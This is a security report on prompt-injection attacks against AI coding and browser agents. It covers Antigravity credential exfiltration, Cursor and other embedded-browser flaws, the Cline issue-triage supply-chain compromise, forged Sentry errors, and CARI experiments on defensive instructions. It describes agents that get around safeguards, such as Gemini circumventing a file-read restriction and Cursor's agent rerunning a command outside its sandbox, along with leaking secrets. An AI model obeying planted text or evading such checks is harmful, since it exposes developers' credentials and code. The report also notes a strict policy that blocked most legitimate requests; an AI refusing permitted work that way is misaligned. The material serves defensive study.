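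Without the attacker's service, the text mostly disappeared because assistants left it out. At the first hop, 32% of the documents written by an infected assistant omitted it, and at the next two hops about 65% did, though few documents got that far. The spreading instruction was intact word for word in 72% to 80% of the remaining copies. The attack reached a second assistant in 50% of healthcare runs but only 10% of personal-productivity runs, though there were only ten runs for each type of work. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes the difference to the structured briefings that healthcare staff hand over.

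A browser agent's report is also a structured briefing. In these tests, the material the assistants omitted was often unrelated to the document they were writing, such as a preference for a brand of drink. But an extra installation step is on topic in a report about installation, so an agent may be less likely to omit it.

Finding text that spreads well can take a lot of work. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find a wording that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant in about a fifth of runs. An attacker may be able to use a model to do this search. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that self-copying injections had emerged during adversarial training of its own models, with no effect outside simulated tools.

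In *CARI* (2026), a coding agent followed a planted instruction to send out an IP address, then wrote an equivalent instruction into the project's testing code, where the next agent found it. The chain continued through all five hops on each of the three models tested. The experiment shows that such a chain is feasible but does not estimate how often one would succeed.

### Chains, hubs and open conversations

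*Mind Viruses* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for when self-copying text spreads through a network. If each contact infects an agent with probability *p*, infections tend to grow exponentially once each agent interacts with more than 1/*p* others. Zhang and colleagues measured a probability of 74% for rewritten text, which puts the threshold at about 1.4 contacts per agent.

In a pipeline with a fixed number of stages, the risk depends on the chance that an injected instruction gets through every handoff, not on whether it can keep spreading indefinitely. If each handoff succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* of them would be *p*ⁿ. At 74%, an instruction would get through two handoffs 55% of the time and five only 22% of the time. Under this model, adding stages would lower the risk, but *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) found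 that injections succeeded in 61% to 72% of attempts and crossed four to six hops before reaching any stage that could intervene. An extra agent that only rewrites the report may drop the instruction by chance, but it doesn't check the report for injections.

The arrangement of the agents seems to matter less than one might expect. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked a planted error, rather than an instruction, through six agent frameworks. The error's final success rate was 94% and 96% in the two frameworks that passed work along a chain, and 99% or more in the two where every agent could talk to every other. The two frameworks with a central hub had the highest rate, close to 100% in LangGraph, and the lowest, 42% in CrewAI. With only two frameworks for each arrangement, other differences in their design could easily hide the effect of the layout.

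### The three routes through the payments report

Suppose again that an attacker has added an unneeded package to the payments library's installation notes. If the browser agent quotes the notes, the coding agent receives the package name and install command intact, which helps the attacker. Quoting also helps a defender, because a scanner can look for known wording in the report and a reviewer can search for the quoted line on the page. Quotation marks and a link may even help the coding agent recognize that the words came from outside.

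Self-copying text works only if the browser agent obeys a command to reproduce it, and a report that contains such a command looks strange to anyone who reads it. The attacker gains little from self-copying when the coding agent is only one handoff away. It becomes more useful if the orchestrator rewrites the report first, or if the attacker wants the coding agent to leave the instruction in the repository for agents that work on it later. Once the instruction is in the repository, deleting the original report or fixing the web page would not remove it.

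The browser agent may instead write that the library depends on the extra package, and list it with the real requirements. A claim like this has a good chance of making it into the agent's report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three systems that search the web and write reports, placing about 130 words of planted text at the end of Reddit threads that were typically 1,000 words long. The planted text made up at most 3.9% of everything the systems retrieved. When a system retrieved it, the finished report mentioned the planted content in 30%, 41% or 53% of cases, depending on the system. The system with the highest rate mentioned it about as often when it read only short search-result snippets, so the surrounding text on a longer page did not dilute the planted text much.

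Those systems only wrote reports, and a coding agent might still decline to act on what it reads. But to do so, it would have to reject advice that the orchestrator had told it to use.

### Advice with no command in it

Injected text is hardest to detect once the browser agent has paraphrased it. Summarizing removes the suspicious wording, such as a demand to ignore the user or a request to repeat the text, so a scanner that looks for orders addressed to an AI system finds nothing. The report only lists a dependency for a library, as a report on installing a library should. A paraphrase got past Claude Sonnet 4 in the same way in Naik and colleagues' tests.

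*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model cannot identify hostile text by asking whether the text changed its behavior, because legitimate evidence changes its behavior too. The coding agent is supposed to install different packages after reading the browser agent's report, so it could not use the report if it treated every such change as an attack.

Xiao argues more generally that a filter that sees only text can't always tell whether a reply is permitted. Two situations can produce exactly the same request, source material and reply, with the reply permitted in one and forbidden in the other. The filter must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one. Xiao constructed 64 such pairs, and a judge that saw only the text got half of the 128 cases right, while a judge that could also consult the policy got all of them right.

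The same reasoning applies to the payments report, where the browser agent could write an identical sentence about the extra package whether the library's maintainers or an attacker had put it on the page. A better classifier would not help if the only difference was who wrote the original text and the report left that out. Replacing the prose with fixed fields might not help either, since a field could hold the package name.

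Unlike a filter, the coding agent can check the claim by looking at whether the payments library's own code uses the package, or by comparing the report with the dependency list that the library's maintainers publish. This works well for an unneeded package, because the report has to falsely list it as a requirement. It works less well for advice that is partly a matter of judgment, such as which version to install or which security setting to turn off during testing, because the coding agent may find nothing authoritative to compare it with.

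## Coding tools with a built-in browser: Google Antigravity, Cursor and others

In the payments pipeline, the browser agent's report is the only link between the web page and the coding agent. Many coding tools now have a built-in browser, which the agent uses to preview the app it is building, read documentation or click through an interface. The browser runs beside the coding agent, often on the developer's computer, so a page may be able to reach files and commands without going through a report.

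Security firms disclosed flaws of this kind in Google's Antigravity in November 2025 and in five other products in October 2026. In some cases, text on a web page led a model to misuse its tools. In others, the page gained access to files or commands through a flaw in the surrounding software, which a better model would not have fixed.

### A poisoned guide in Antigravity

Antigravity is a code editor built around agents that run on Google's Gemini models. Its main agent can read and edit a project, run commands and start a browser subagent to open web pages. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published within days of the editor's launch, demonstrated an attack on a task much like the payments library example. The user wants to add an Oracle payments feature to an application, finds an implementation guide online and gives Gemini the link.

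At handoff 1, the guide contained an instruction in type too small for a person to notice. Antigravity's main agent opened the page itself, so there was no handoff 2, and an agent with write access read the attacker's exact words. The attacker told Gemini to send code and credentials to a tool that would supposedly help the user understand the project. The tool did not exist, but Gemini concluded that it had to use the tool to complete the integration.

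At handoff 3, Gemini collected pieces of the user's code and then the credentials, which included keys to an Amazon cloud account. The default settings are supposed to stop the agent from reading the file that held the credentials, but Gemini got around the restriction. It then wrote the code and credentials into a web address on a site the attacker could monitor.

In the last step, the coding agent handed work back to a browser agent, a handoff that the payments pipeline does not have. Gemini started the browser subagent and told it to open the address. A browser sends the address to the site when it requests a page, so the credentials appeared in the attacker's log when the subagent opened it. Antigravity restricts its browser to a list of approved sites, but the default list included a service where anyone can record incoming requests. The attack did not use handoff 4, and it finished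 before there was any change to review.

### The browser as an exit

The browser agent in the payments example could only open pages and write a report, but opening a page is enough to leak data if an attacker influences the address. Readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, disagreed about whether Gemini's subagent had changed anything in the outside world. One argued that it "only sent a request to the internet like any other". That is a fair description, so a rule against changing things would not have stopped the leak.

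In PromptArmor's demonstration, the main agent read the guide, and the browser subagent only sent the data out. In the payments pipeline, the browser agent could both bring in the attacker's instruction and send data out. Its report might contain the instruction, and the hijacked coding agent might then ask it to look up an error at an address that contains one of the shop's secret keys. A check on the browser agent's reports would miss that request because it goes from the coding agent to the browser agent. The designer would also have to control which addresses the coding agent can pass to the browser.

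Disabling the browser would not have made Antigravity safe either, because PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out without it.

A user watching the agent could have stopped it, but Antigravity does not encourage users to watch. Under the recommended settings, which PromptArmor accepted during setup, Gemini decides when to ask a person to review its plans and commands. The editor also lets users run several agents in the background and check on them later. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, published one worked example and no success rate, so its disclosure shows that the leak was possible but not how often the attack would work.

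### Google's response and a second leak

Antigravity warns users about the risk of data leaks when they first open it. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google already knew about the problem, and published its findings without first reporting them privately.

In a Hacker News discussion of the disclosure, Willison pointed to Google's bug-reporting page, which listed leaks through the browser agent as known issues. Google was working on fixes and would not reward researchers for reporting these leaks. However, *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) relays another researcher's account that Google had called a similar leak intended behavior, which is hard to reconcile with its plan to fix the known issues.

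Antigravity inherited some of its flaws from Windsurf, an earlier AI editor. Google had licensed Windsurf's code for about $2.4 billion and based Antigravity on it. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five flaws, including one that let injected text run commands. The post's author had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025 and found them again in Antigravity.

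Google fixed a separate flaw that let an injection run code despite Antigravity's restrictive security mode (*Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*). But the security firm CovertSwarm ran its own tests some time after the launch and reported that the vulnerabilities found in the first days were still there.

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, got data out of Antigravity by a different route. Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, hid an instruction in a part of a web page that visitors would not normally read. They worded it like the log of a failed build followed by repair steps, similar to the false errors in the Cornell Tech experiments. The agent retrieved a secret key that the researchers had planted on the machine. The editor then sent the key out in a request for an image to display in its chat window.

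The user in this test had told the agent to follow the page's instructions, which made the attack easier. Antigravity did ask for approval before acting, but it described the action as generating a "visual debug token" and didn't show the command or the destination. Odson and Morris conclude that a permission prompt protects users only if it names the real command and destination. The approval request was effectively another free-form report written by a model that the attacker had already misled, so the user was in much the same position as the Cornell Tech orchestrators.

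Odson and Morris also argue that there is no single line of code to patch. This is true of the model's susceptibility to injected instructions, because an attacker can reword them indefinitely. But ordinary software sends the data out, and Google could stop the editor from loading images from unknown sites whether or not the model follows those instructions.

### Three rules that built-in browsers relaxed

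Ordinary browsers treat every page as potentially hostile. In *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Zorz (2026) lists three resulting rules: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write in the address bar. A related protection, the same-origin policy, keeps an unsafe site in one tab away from a bank account in another. Browsers have had it since 1995, according to the University of Washington's account of its research on AI browsers.

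Adding an agent to a browser can weaken these protections. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several AI browsers that spread false information or leaked data from one site to another. The firm blames inadequate isolation and compares the attacks to older ones that web developers spent years learning to prevent.

On 29 October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported similar problems in the browsers inside five coding tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The vendors had relaxed the usual restrictions so that the AI could preview local projects or read what a tab displayed, and in each product at least one of the three rules no longer held. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, called the pattern EMBRACE, short for an embedded browser that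 people trust like a real one.

Forever Security has a commercial interest because it sells monitoring for AI agents on company computers. A week earlier, its *Markdown Is the New Executable* had described malware on a customer's machine that tried to plant instructions for coding agents in the Downloads folder. It also invited readers to book a product demonstration. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, calls the EMBRACE report partly advertising but finds its technical details well documented. The vendors' reactions also support the report. Cursor and GitHub fixed their products, and Microsoft rejected the report, saying that another safeguard covered the problem.

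### One keypress in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Cornelißen, its browser gave every web page an interface for putting content directly into the box where the developer writes requests to the agent. Forever Security built a page with a harmless-looking setup button that concealed a command. The agent read the command and proposed running it, which the developer could approve by pressing Enter once.

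In the test, the command installed a package whose installation script opened the computer's calculator. A real attacker could have started any program with the developer's full privileges. The package is a hostile version of the extra dependency in the payments example, and its script ran at handoff 3, long before a reviewer or an automated build would have seen the package.

The page's text also arrived in the request box, where text normally comes from the developer, and it lacked the tool tag that a fetched page normally carries. Even a model that had learned never to take orders from web pages might have acted on it, because its position gave no sign that it came from a web page.

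Cursor's sandbox blocked the installation at first, but the agent reran the command without the sandbox, which the page had not told it to do. The attack did not work reliably with every model, so the model's judgment made some difference. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever Security reported it, but published no security notice and did not reply to the researchers.

### Local files and a false address

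In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, the attack began with a project folder instead of a website. The developer downloads what looks like an ordinary financial report and asks the assistant to set it up according to the project's instructions. The assistant offers a link to a page inside the project. When the developer clicks it, code in the page can read files elsewhere on the disk and send them to the attacker without any visible sign. Codex did not restrict local pages to their project folder, and VS Code and Claude Desktop did so only partly. On its own test machine, Forever Security recovered keys for logging in to other computers and tokens for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. If a stolen token allowed publishing, the attacker could release a malicious version of the developer's packages, which other people's automated builds would then download.

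The flaw in Copilot let a page make the browser show the address of GitHub's login page while it displayed the attacker's own form. Copilot's agent received the same false address as the user. A browser agent that named the source of its findings would therefore have named the wrong site, and a coding agent that checked the name would have found nothing wrong.

Forever Security confirmed the Copilot flaw on 26 September, according to Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026), but GitHub fixed it before the researchers reported it. The table shows each product's status at the end of October 2026.

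| Product | What a page or local file could do | Date of Forever Security's report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Put a command before the agent | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false address | None before the fix | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk | 23 July | Anthropic accepted another firm's report; no announced fix |
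| Codex | Read files across the disk | 27 July | Not fixed; OpenAI said it was working on it |
| VS Code | Read files across the disk | 10 September | Not fixed; Microsoft rejected the report |

OpenAI never answered the researchers, but it told the technology news site The Register that it knew about the problem. On 30 October, Cornelißen found no relevant fix in the release notes for the latest versions of Codex (29 October) and VS Code (28 October). Cornelißen advises developers not to open other people's local pages in either tool's browser until fixes arrive, and to inspect an unfamiliar project before asking an agent to set it up.

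### The dispute over trusted folders

Microsoft rejected the report because VS Code already asks developers whether they trust a project folder, a feature called Workspace Trust. Anthropic initially rejected the Claude Desktop report for the same reason. By this reasoning, developers who mark a folder as trusted have accepted the consequences of opening its contents. The argument has some force, because developers routinely run the code in projects they trust, and a program running under a developer's account can usually read that person's files without a browser.

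Weizman told Zorz that the trust prompt "provides zero protection to the user". Weizman thinks everybody accepts it, because an AI coding tool is useless in a project that the developer hasn't trusted.

The security firm Mindgard made the same complaint about Antigravity, where users have to trust a project before they can use any core features. Mindgard said VS Code is different because developers can decline and still do most of their work. So Weizman's objection seems to apply less to VS Code as an ordinary editor than to its use with an agent.

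A better reply to the vendors is that VS Code and Claude Desktop both try to confine a local page to its project folder. Their makers evidently did not mean trust in one folder to give access to the whole disk, so a gap in that confinement is a defect even if the developer thought carefully before trusting the folder. Anthropic's handling of the issue also suggests that the gap is a defect. It declined the report that Forever Security filed on 23 July, then accepted an equivalent one that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day.

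Folder trust also has little to do with web pages. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the folder was the user's own project and was safe to trust, but the hostile text came from a website. Similarly, in the payments library case, a developer who trusts the shop's repository has not decided to trust the documentation page. Antigravity's trust dialog warns that the project's files may lead an agent to take unsafe actions, which Mindgard considers far too narrow a description of the danger.

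### A page that reached Cursor's cloud agent

Cursor's cloud agents work on a repository inside a remote container, and some sessions include a browser. Until 31 March 2026, a page open in that browser could connect to the agent's own software through an endpoint that did not check who was connecting. An attacker's page could use the connection to run code in the agent's session, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-61613 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw. According to the full description, which Rapid7 reproduces, the attacker could also access the repository's contents, stored credentials and access tokens for GitHub. Cursor fixed the flaw by requiring authentication.

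The public learned of it three and a half months later. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61613* (2026) gives the publication date as 15 July and the title as "Cloud Agent Browser Sandbox Escape". The title is slightly misleading, because the attacker's code escaped the browser but, according to the description, remained within the agent's own sandbox or session. The escape was still serious because the session held the repository and the tokens, and a stolen token may work from anywhere until it expires.

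The published severity score is based on an attacker who needs no account and a user who does nothing unusual. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61613* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as high severity and classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function, a standard category of software error that can also occur in products without AI.

### Persuasion and direct access

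The two Antigravity leaks were persuasion flaws because each harmful step depended on Gemini, which could have refused to collect the credentials or to put them in an address. CVE-2026-61613 was a direct-access flaw. Once the page was open in the cloud agent's browser, the page's code could contact the endpoint even if no model had read the page, so a model completely immune to prompt injection would have been just as exposed.

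Restricting the text passed between agents helps only against attacks that work by persuading an agent. If the browser agent in the payments pipeline could return only a version number and a yes or no, an injected instruction would be unlikely to cross handoff 2. But a page that can connect directly to the coding agent's software can bypass handoff 2, so the attack would proceed even if the browser agent filled in both fields correctly. Restricting text also wouldn't prevent attacks through the file-reading flaws in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, where the assistant's part ended when it offered the link.

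In Cursor's EMBRACE flaw, the browser's interface gave the page direct access to the agent's request box, but the agent still had to propose the command and the developer had to press Enter. Blocking that access would have helped whichever model the agent used. Limiting a browser agent's reports would not have helped, because the page's text never went through a report.

Weizman described another combination in *ThisBash Escape* in November 2026. Anthropic's Dispatch feature lets people send jobs from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. A malicious browser extension that could control the Claude website could also send such jobs, even to a different computer signed in to the same account. Claude had little reason to refuse a request that arrived through the user's own channel, and there was no reliable way to tell who had sent it. Anthropic is retiring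 Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same basic design.

An attacker who persuades an agent to open a web page can also use that page to attack the browser directly. The security vendor OX Security found that Cursor and Windsurf contained outdated browser components with at least 94 known vulnerabilities. In its demonstration, a link gave Cursor a prompt to open a hostile site, which then crashed the browser component. OX Security says the same kind of flaw could be used to run code, although it demonstrated only the crash. Scanning the prompt for malicious code would have found nothing, because the prompt contained only a request to visit a page.

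Direct-access flaws are easier to repair than prompt injection, for which developers have no comparable fix. Once Cursor's endpoint required authentication, an attacker could not get past it by wording a request more convincingly.

Direct-access flaws are also easy to overlook in a design that treats a pipeline as a series of messages between models. A browser agent can have its own context window, few tools and a tightly restricted report, and still run its browser on the same machine as the coding agent. If the shop's developer ran that browser in a separate container, with no repository, no keys and no connection to the coding agent's software, a flaw like CVE-2026-61613 would give an attacker control of little more than the browser session.

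## Issues and error reports handed to coding agents

Even if the browser is isolated, outside text can reach a coding agent through bug trackers and monitoring tools that developers connect to it. People use bug trackers to file issues, which are written reports of faults and requests, and monitoring tools collect error messages from running software. A stranger can easily file an issue on a public project, and some monitoring tools accept error messages from anyone.

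In these systems, a single handoff replaces the first two in the payments pipeline. Ordinary software fetches the issue or error and passes it to the coding agent word for word, so no browser agent is involved that might omit an attacker's instruction or make it less clear.

### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding tool that runs as a VS Code extension or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort new GitHub issues. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue. It only had to write a first response, but it could also edit files, fetch web pages and run commands.

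In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that Cline's software inserted each issue's title directly into the prompt that gave Claude its assignment. Text written by a stranger therefore reached Claude as part of the assignment, without even a tag marking it as tool output.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the maintainers had limited the agent on GitHub to reading the repository and writing to issues. Khan found that the only secret it could directly access was the API key billed for its use of Claude. These limits suggested that a hijacked agent could do little more than run up a bill and post unwanted comments.

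An attacker who could run code in Cline's issue-sorting job could reach the publishing tokens through a cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves automated jobs from fetching them again. On GitHub, jobs that run on a project's main branch share a cache, even if their authors never set them up to use one. Cline's nightly release job loaded packages from that cache, then built and published a test version. The attacker could plant altered packages in the cache, and the release job would later run them with access to the publishing tokens.

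Those tokens also worked for the versions that most people install. The two stores that carry Cline's extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie each token to a publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, Cline used the same package for the nightly and ordinary releases of its command-line tool.

The issue-sorting agent had no permission to publish anything, but it could do so through a storage area that two jobs shared. A review of the agent's permissions would not have revealed this. Code reviewers would not have caught the attack either, because it did not require any change to Cline's source code.

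### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first step, using a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. Part of the issue title imitated a tool error, much like the false errors the Cornell Tech researchers passed between agents. Khan inferred the later steps from Cline's configuration and from experience with the same cache technique on other projects.

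Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried to reach the company three more times and received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

Someone else had probably already exploited the vulnerability. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering, possibly with a tool Khan had released. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every exposed token.

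Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but the package had a new installation script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform. About eight hours later Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token.

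The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads during those hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The number of people affected is probably lower, because automated builds download packages too. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the same script could have installed malware. Cline found no sign that the attacker had taken any user's data.

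Khan's warning that an attacker could reach millions of developers was mainly about the VS Code extension, for which Cline had announced 5 million installs. The attacker never published a version of the extension. Cline had replaced the tokens for both stores, and it traced every extension release from the period to an authorised build.

In *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the security company Snyk writes that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. That cannot be quite right, because Cline had removed the issue-sorting agent on the day of the disclosure. Whoever published version 2.3.0 must have used a token stolen earlier. The unauthorised release probably began with a prompt injection, since that agent is the most obvious way in. This is not proven, because Khan calls the entry route unclear, and neither Khan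 nor Cline identifies an issue that carried the attack.

Cline has dropped its issue-sorting agents and says any replacement will have read-only access and no command line. It also stopped its release jobs from using the shared cache and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular build, a step towards keeping secrets out of automated builds. In its post-mortem, Cline describes giving a command line to a model that reads strangers' text as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This illustrates the rule of thumb that a model's privileges should be lowered to those of its sources, because otherwise the sources gain the model's privileges.

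### Agentjacking: false errors in Sentry

In June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that secures AI agents, described an attack through Sentry, a popular tool for tracking errors in live software. Many website errors happen in visitors' browsers, so a site's public code includes a key that lets those browsers send reports to Sentry. Nobody can use the key to read data, and Sentry tells developers it is safe to publish. As long as only people read the reports, a forged one could do little more than waste a developer's time.

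Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how a fake error report can make a coding agent run an attacker's command. The attacker copies the Sentry key from a website and uses it to send Sentry an invented error, with a supposed fix that includes a command to run. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the project's unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches the error through Sentry's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker's text looks just like Sentry's own guidance, and the agent runs the command with all the developer's privileges.

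Anyone who visits the website can supply the text used in this attack, which Sentry's MCP server then delivers to the coding agent. The server cannot run the command itself, so a developer who assessed the Sentry connection separately might reasonably have judged it harmless. The danger arises when the server is combined with an agent that has a command line. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that the attack can expose a developer's Git credentials and the addresses of private repositories.

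Tenet reported an 85% success rate across several coding agents. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among them. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026), agents at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, ran Tenet's harmless test package. Because these agents were in use at real companies, the result is more persuasive than a laboratory demonstration. But the 85% is hard to interpret, because The Hacker News gives more than 100 as the number of organisations tested, while Hackread gives it as the number whose agents ran the code.

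Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that let strangers inject errors. This is not a count of successful attacks. An organisation is at risk only if it has also connected a coding agent to Sentry and allowed the agent to run commands.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It did add a filter for one string. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes this as treating the symptom and argues that the flaw extends beyond Sentry, because agents handle support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation in the same way.

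Sentry cannot reliably tell a forged error from a real one, because any visitor's browser may send either. But it could fix the formatting. Its MCP server returned a stranger's text in a form that looked like Sentry's own advice, and ordinary software can keep the two visibly separate. An agent might still follow the false resolution, but the text would no longer appear to come from Sentry.

Tenet argues that firewalls and other security tools miss the attack because every action in it is authorised. That describes a confused deputy well, but Tenet goes too far in claiming that nothing catches the attack. A developer who reads each command before approving it could stop the attack, and so could a sandbox that blocks downloads of unfamiliar packages. Instructions to the model were less useful. The Next Web reports that agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data.

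Researchers found a related problem in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code, tasks and builds. Hidden injections there can manipulate a coding agent into accessing sensitive data with the developer's permissions, according to *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026). As in Naik and colleagues' attack, access controls do not help. Reviewing an item before giving it to the agent does not help much either if the injected text is not visible on the screen. Many Azure DevOps projects are private, though, so an attacker might first need an account in the organisation or some other way to get text into the project.

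### Errors returned while the agent works

A forged Sentry report stays in a database until somebody asks about it. By contrast, *CARI* (October 2026), the source of the five-hop chain of coding agents described earlier, mainly examines attackers who can reply to a coding agent while it works.

In large software projects, one team often runs a server while another builds the programs that use it. When a test fails, the second team's coding agent reads the server's error message and tries to fix the fault. The server's owner is allowed to report errors but not to access the other team's files, keys or command line. In the study, an attacker controls the server and uses its error messages to gain that access.

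The study used four versions of a small purpose-built to-do-list application, each in a different programming language. A coding agent had to repair a failing test, and while it worked, the server returned an error message with a false explanation and a supposed fix. The ten attacks included stealing keys, installing an unneeded package, deleting the agent's activity records and trapping the agent in a loop of retries. Each attack ran 15 times for every combination of language and model, in isolated environments with fake keys. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action.

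The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. Success rates ranged from 86.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to 99.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 95.8%. The programming language made almost no difference. The attack closest to the payments example, installing a package the attacker chose, worked in all 300 of its trials.

Those trials used mini-swe-agent, a research program for running coding agents. The attacks succeeded less often in commercial tools. On the Python version of the application, the overall attack success rate with GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7% in mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in Codex, and with Sonnet 4.5 from 98.0% in mini-swe-agent to 58.7% in Claude Code. Both commercial tools ran with default settings, which in this setup let the agents act without human approval.

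Most of the improvement came from a few attacks. For example, neither tool ever changed file permissions or added the attacker's login key. But Codex installed the unneeded package in 14 of 15 trials, and Claude Code in all 15. The resistance was also partly superficial, since revised versions of three largely unsuccessful attacks worked in 33% to 73% of trials.

An attacker who controls a live server, unlike the author of a fixed web page, can choose each message according to what the agent has just done. In one experiment, such a server led agents to collect network information in two rounds and then steal credentials. All three models tested completed the sequence in all 15 trials.

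In the retry attack, the server sent the agent instructions to expect failures and keep going until the hundredth attempt. Successful attacks used about 2,000 times as many tokens on average as the normal job. Codestral raises that average, but the other four models still used between 491 and 1,340 times as many. The researchers set no limit on the number of steps, and a simple cap would prevent most of this waste.

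### The same words in three places

In a further experiment, the researchers gave agents the same malicious text in a debugging document, a log of the failure or the server's live reply. They told the agent to look at whichever source contained the text, so the agent always read it. Each figure in the table combines 45 trials covering three harmful actions.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
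|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Server's live reply | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The agents were therefore far more likely to follow an instruction when it came back as the result of an action they had just tried. This may be because a live error keeps the agent from finishing its job, while a document is only something to consult.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between live replies and documents. The study's attacks were worded as reports of failed tests, which suit a live reply but look out of place in a document. An attacker targeting documentation would write something that belongs there, such as an extra installation step, so the low figure for documents gives little reassurance about the payments library's web page.

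The false errors in Sentry fall between the log and the live reply. The agent did not cause the error, but the developer had asked it to fix the error, and the attacker had written the text to fit an error report. This may help explain why Tenet's 85% is higher than either model's figure for the log, although the two studies used different agents and attacks.

### Two sets of instructions as a defence

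*CARI* also tested two sets of instructions meant to help agents resist attacks. One gave a general warning that error messages and tool outputs might contain unsafe instructions. The other was a detailed policy that forbade particular kinds of action, such as reading keys, changing permissions and installing packages chosen by an attacker. To measure how much these defenses interfered with legitimate work, the study paired each attack with a legitimate request that arrived in the same way.

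The last two columns cover only packages, with 15 trials for each figure.

| Instructions | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed | Unneeded package installed | Needed package installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% | 40% | 100% |
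| Detailed policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% | 0% | 20% |

The general warning made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.5. The detailed policy stopped most attacks on both models, but it also made them fail more legitimate requests than most developers would accept, especially GPT-5.4-mini, which failed four out of five.

The package columns are the most relevant to the payments library. After the general warning, GPT-5.4-mini installed neither the attacker's package nor the one the project needed, so it was safe but useless for the job. Sonnet 4.5 did better under the detailed policy, installing the needed package every time but also the attacker's in six of 15 trials. However, the needed package was a well-known Python library, and the model may have recognised its name, so it might not install a new payments library as reliably.

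The detailed policy worked best against the retry loop. It stopped the loop completely on both models without blocking any legitimate rebuilds, because an order to repeat a step a hundred times stands out from normal work. Installing a package looks the same whoever suggested it, which is also why a permission check fails at handoff 3.

### Why error reports carry instructions so well

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix whatever is broken, an attacker who writes the error report helps define the task, because the report describes the problem and often suggests what to change. A request to edit a file or install a package then looks like part of the job, since repairing software usually involves such steps. The attacker has less room when the developer asks for a specific feature, such as support for a payments library, because the developer has already chosen the goal and any extra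 step has to fit with it.

Genuine error reports contain commands, file paths and fragments of code, which a filter might treat as suspicious elsewhere. A project also cannot simply refuse reports from strangers, because outsiders often find faults that the maintainers have missed.

Tenet describes the agent as acting on a Sentry error "just as a developer would", except that the agent cannot verify whether a real crash produced it. This seems to overstate the difference. Neither can tell from the text alone, but a coding agent with a command line can, like a developer, look at the code and try to reproduce the fault. Doing so would expose some wholly invented errors, though many real crashes are also hard to reproduce.

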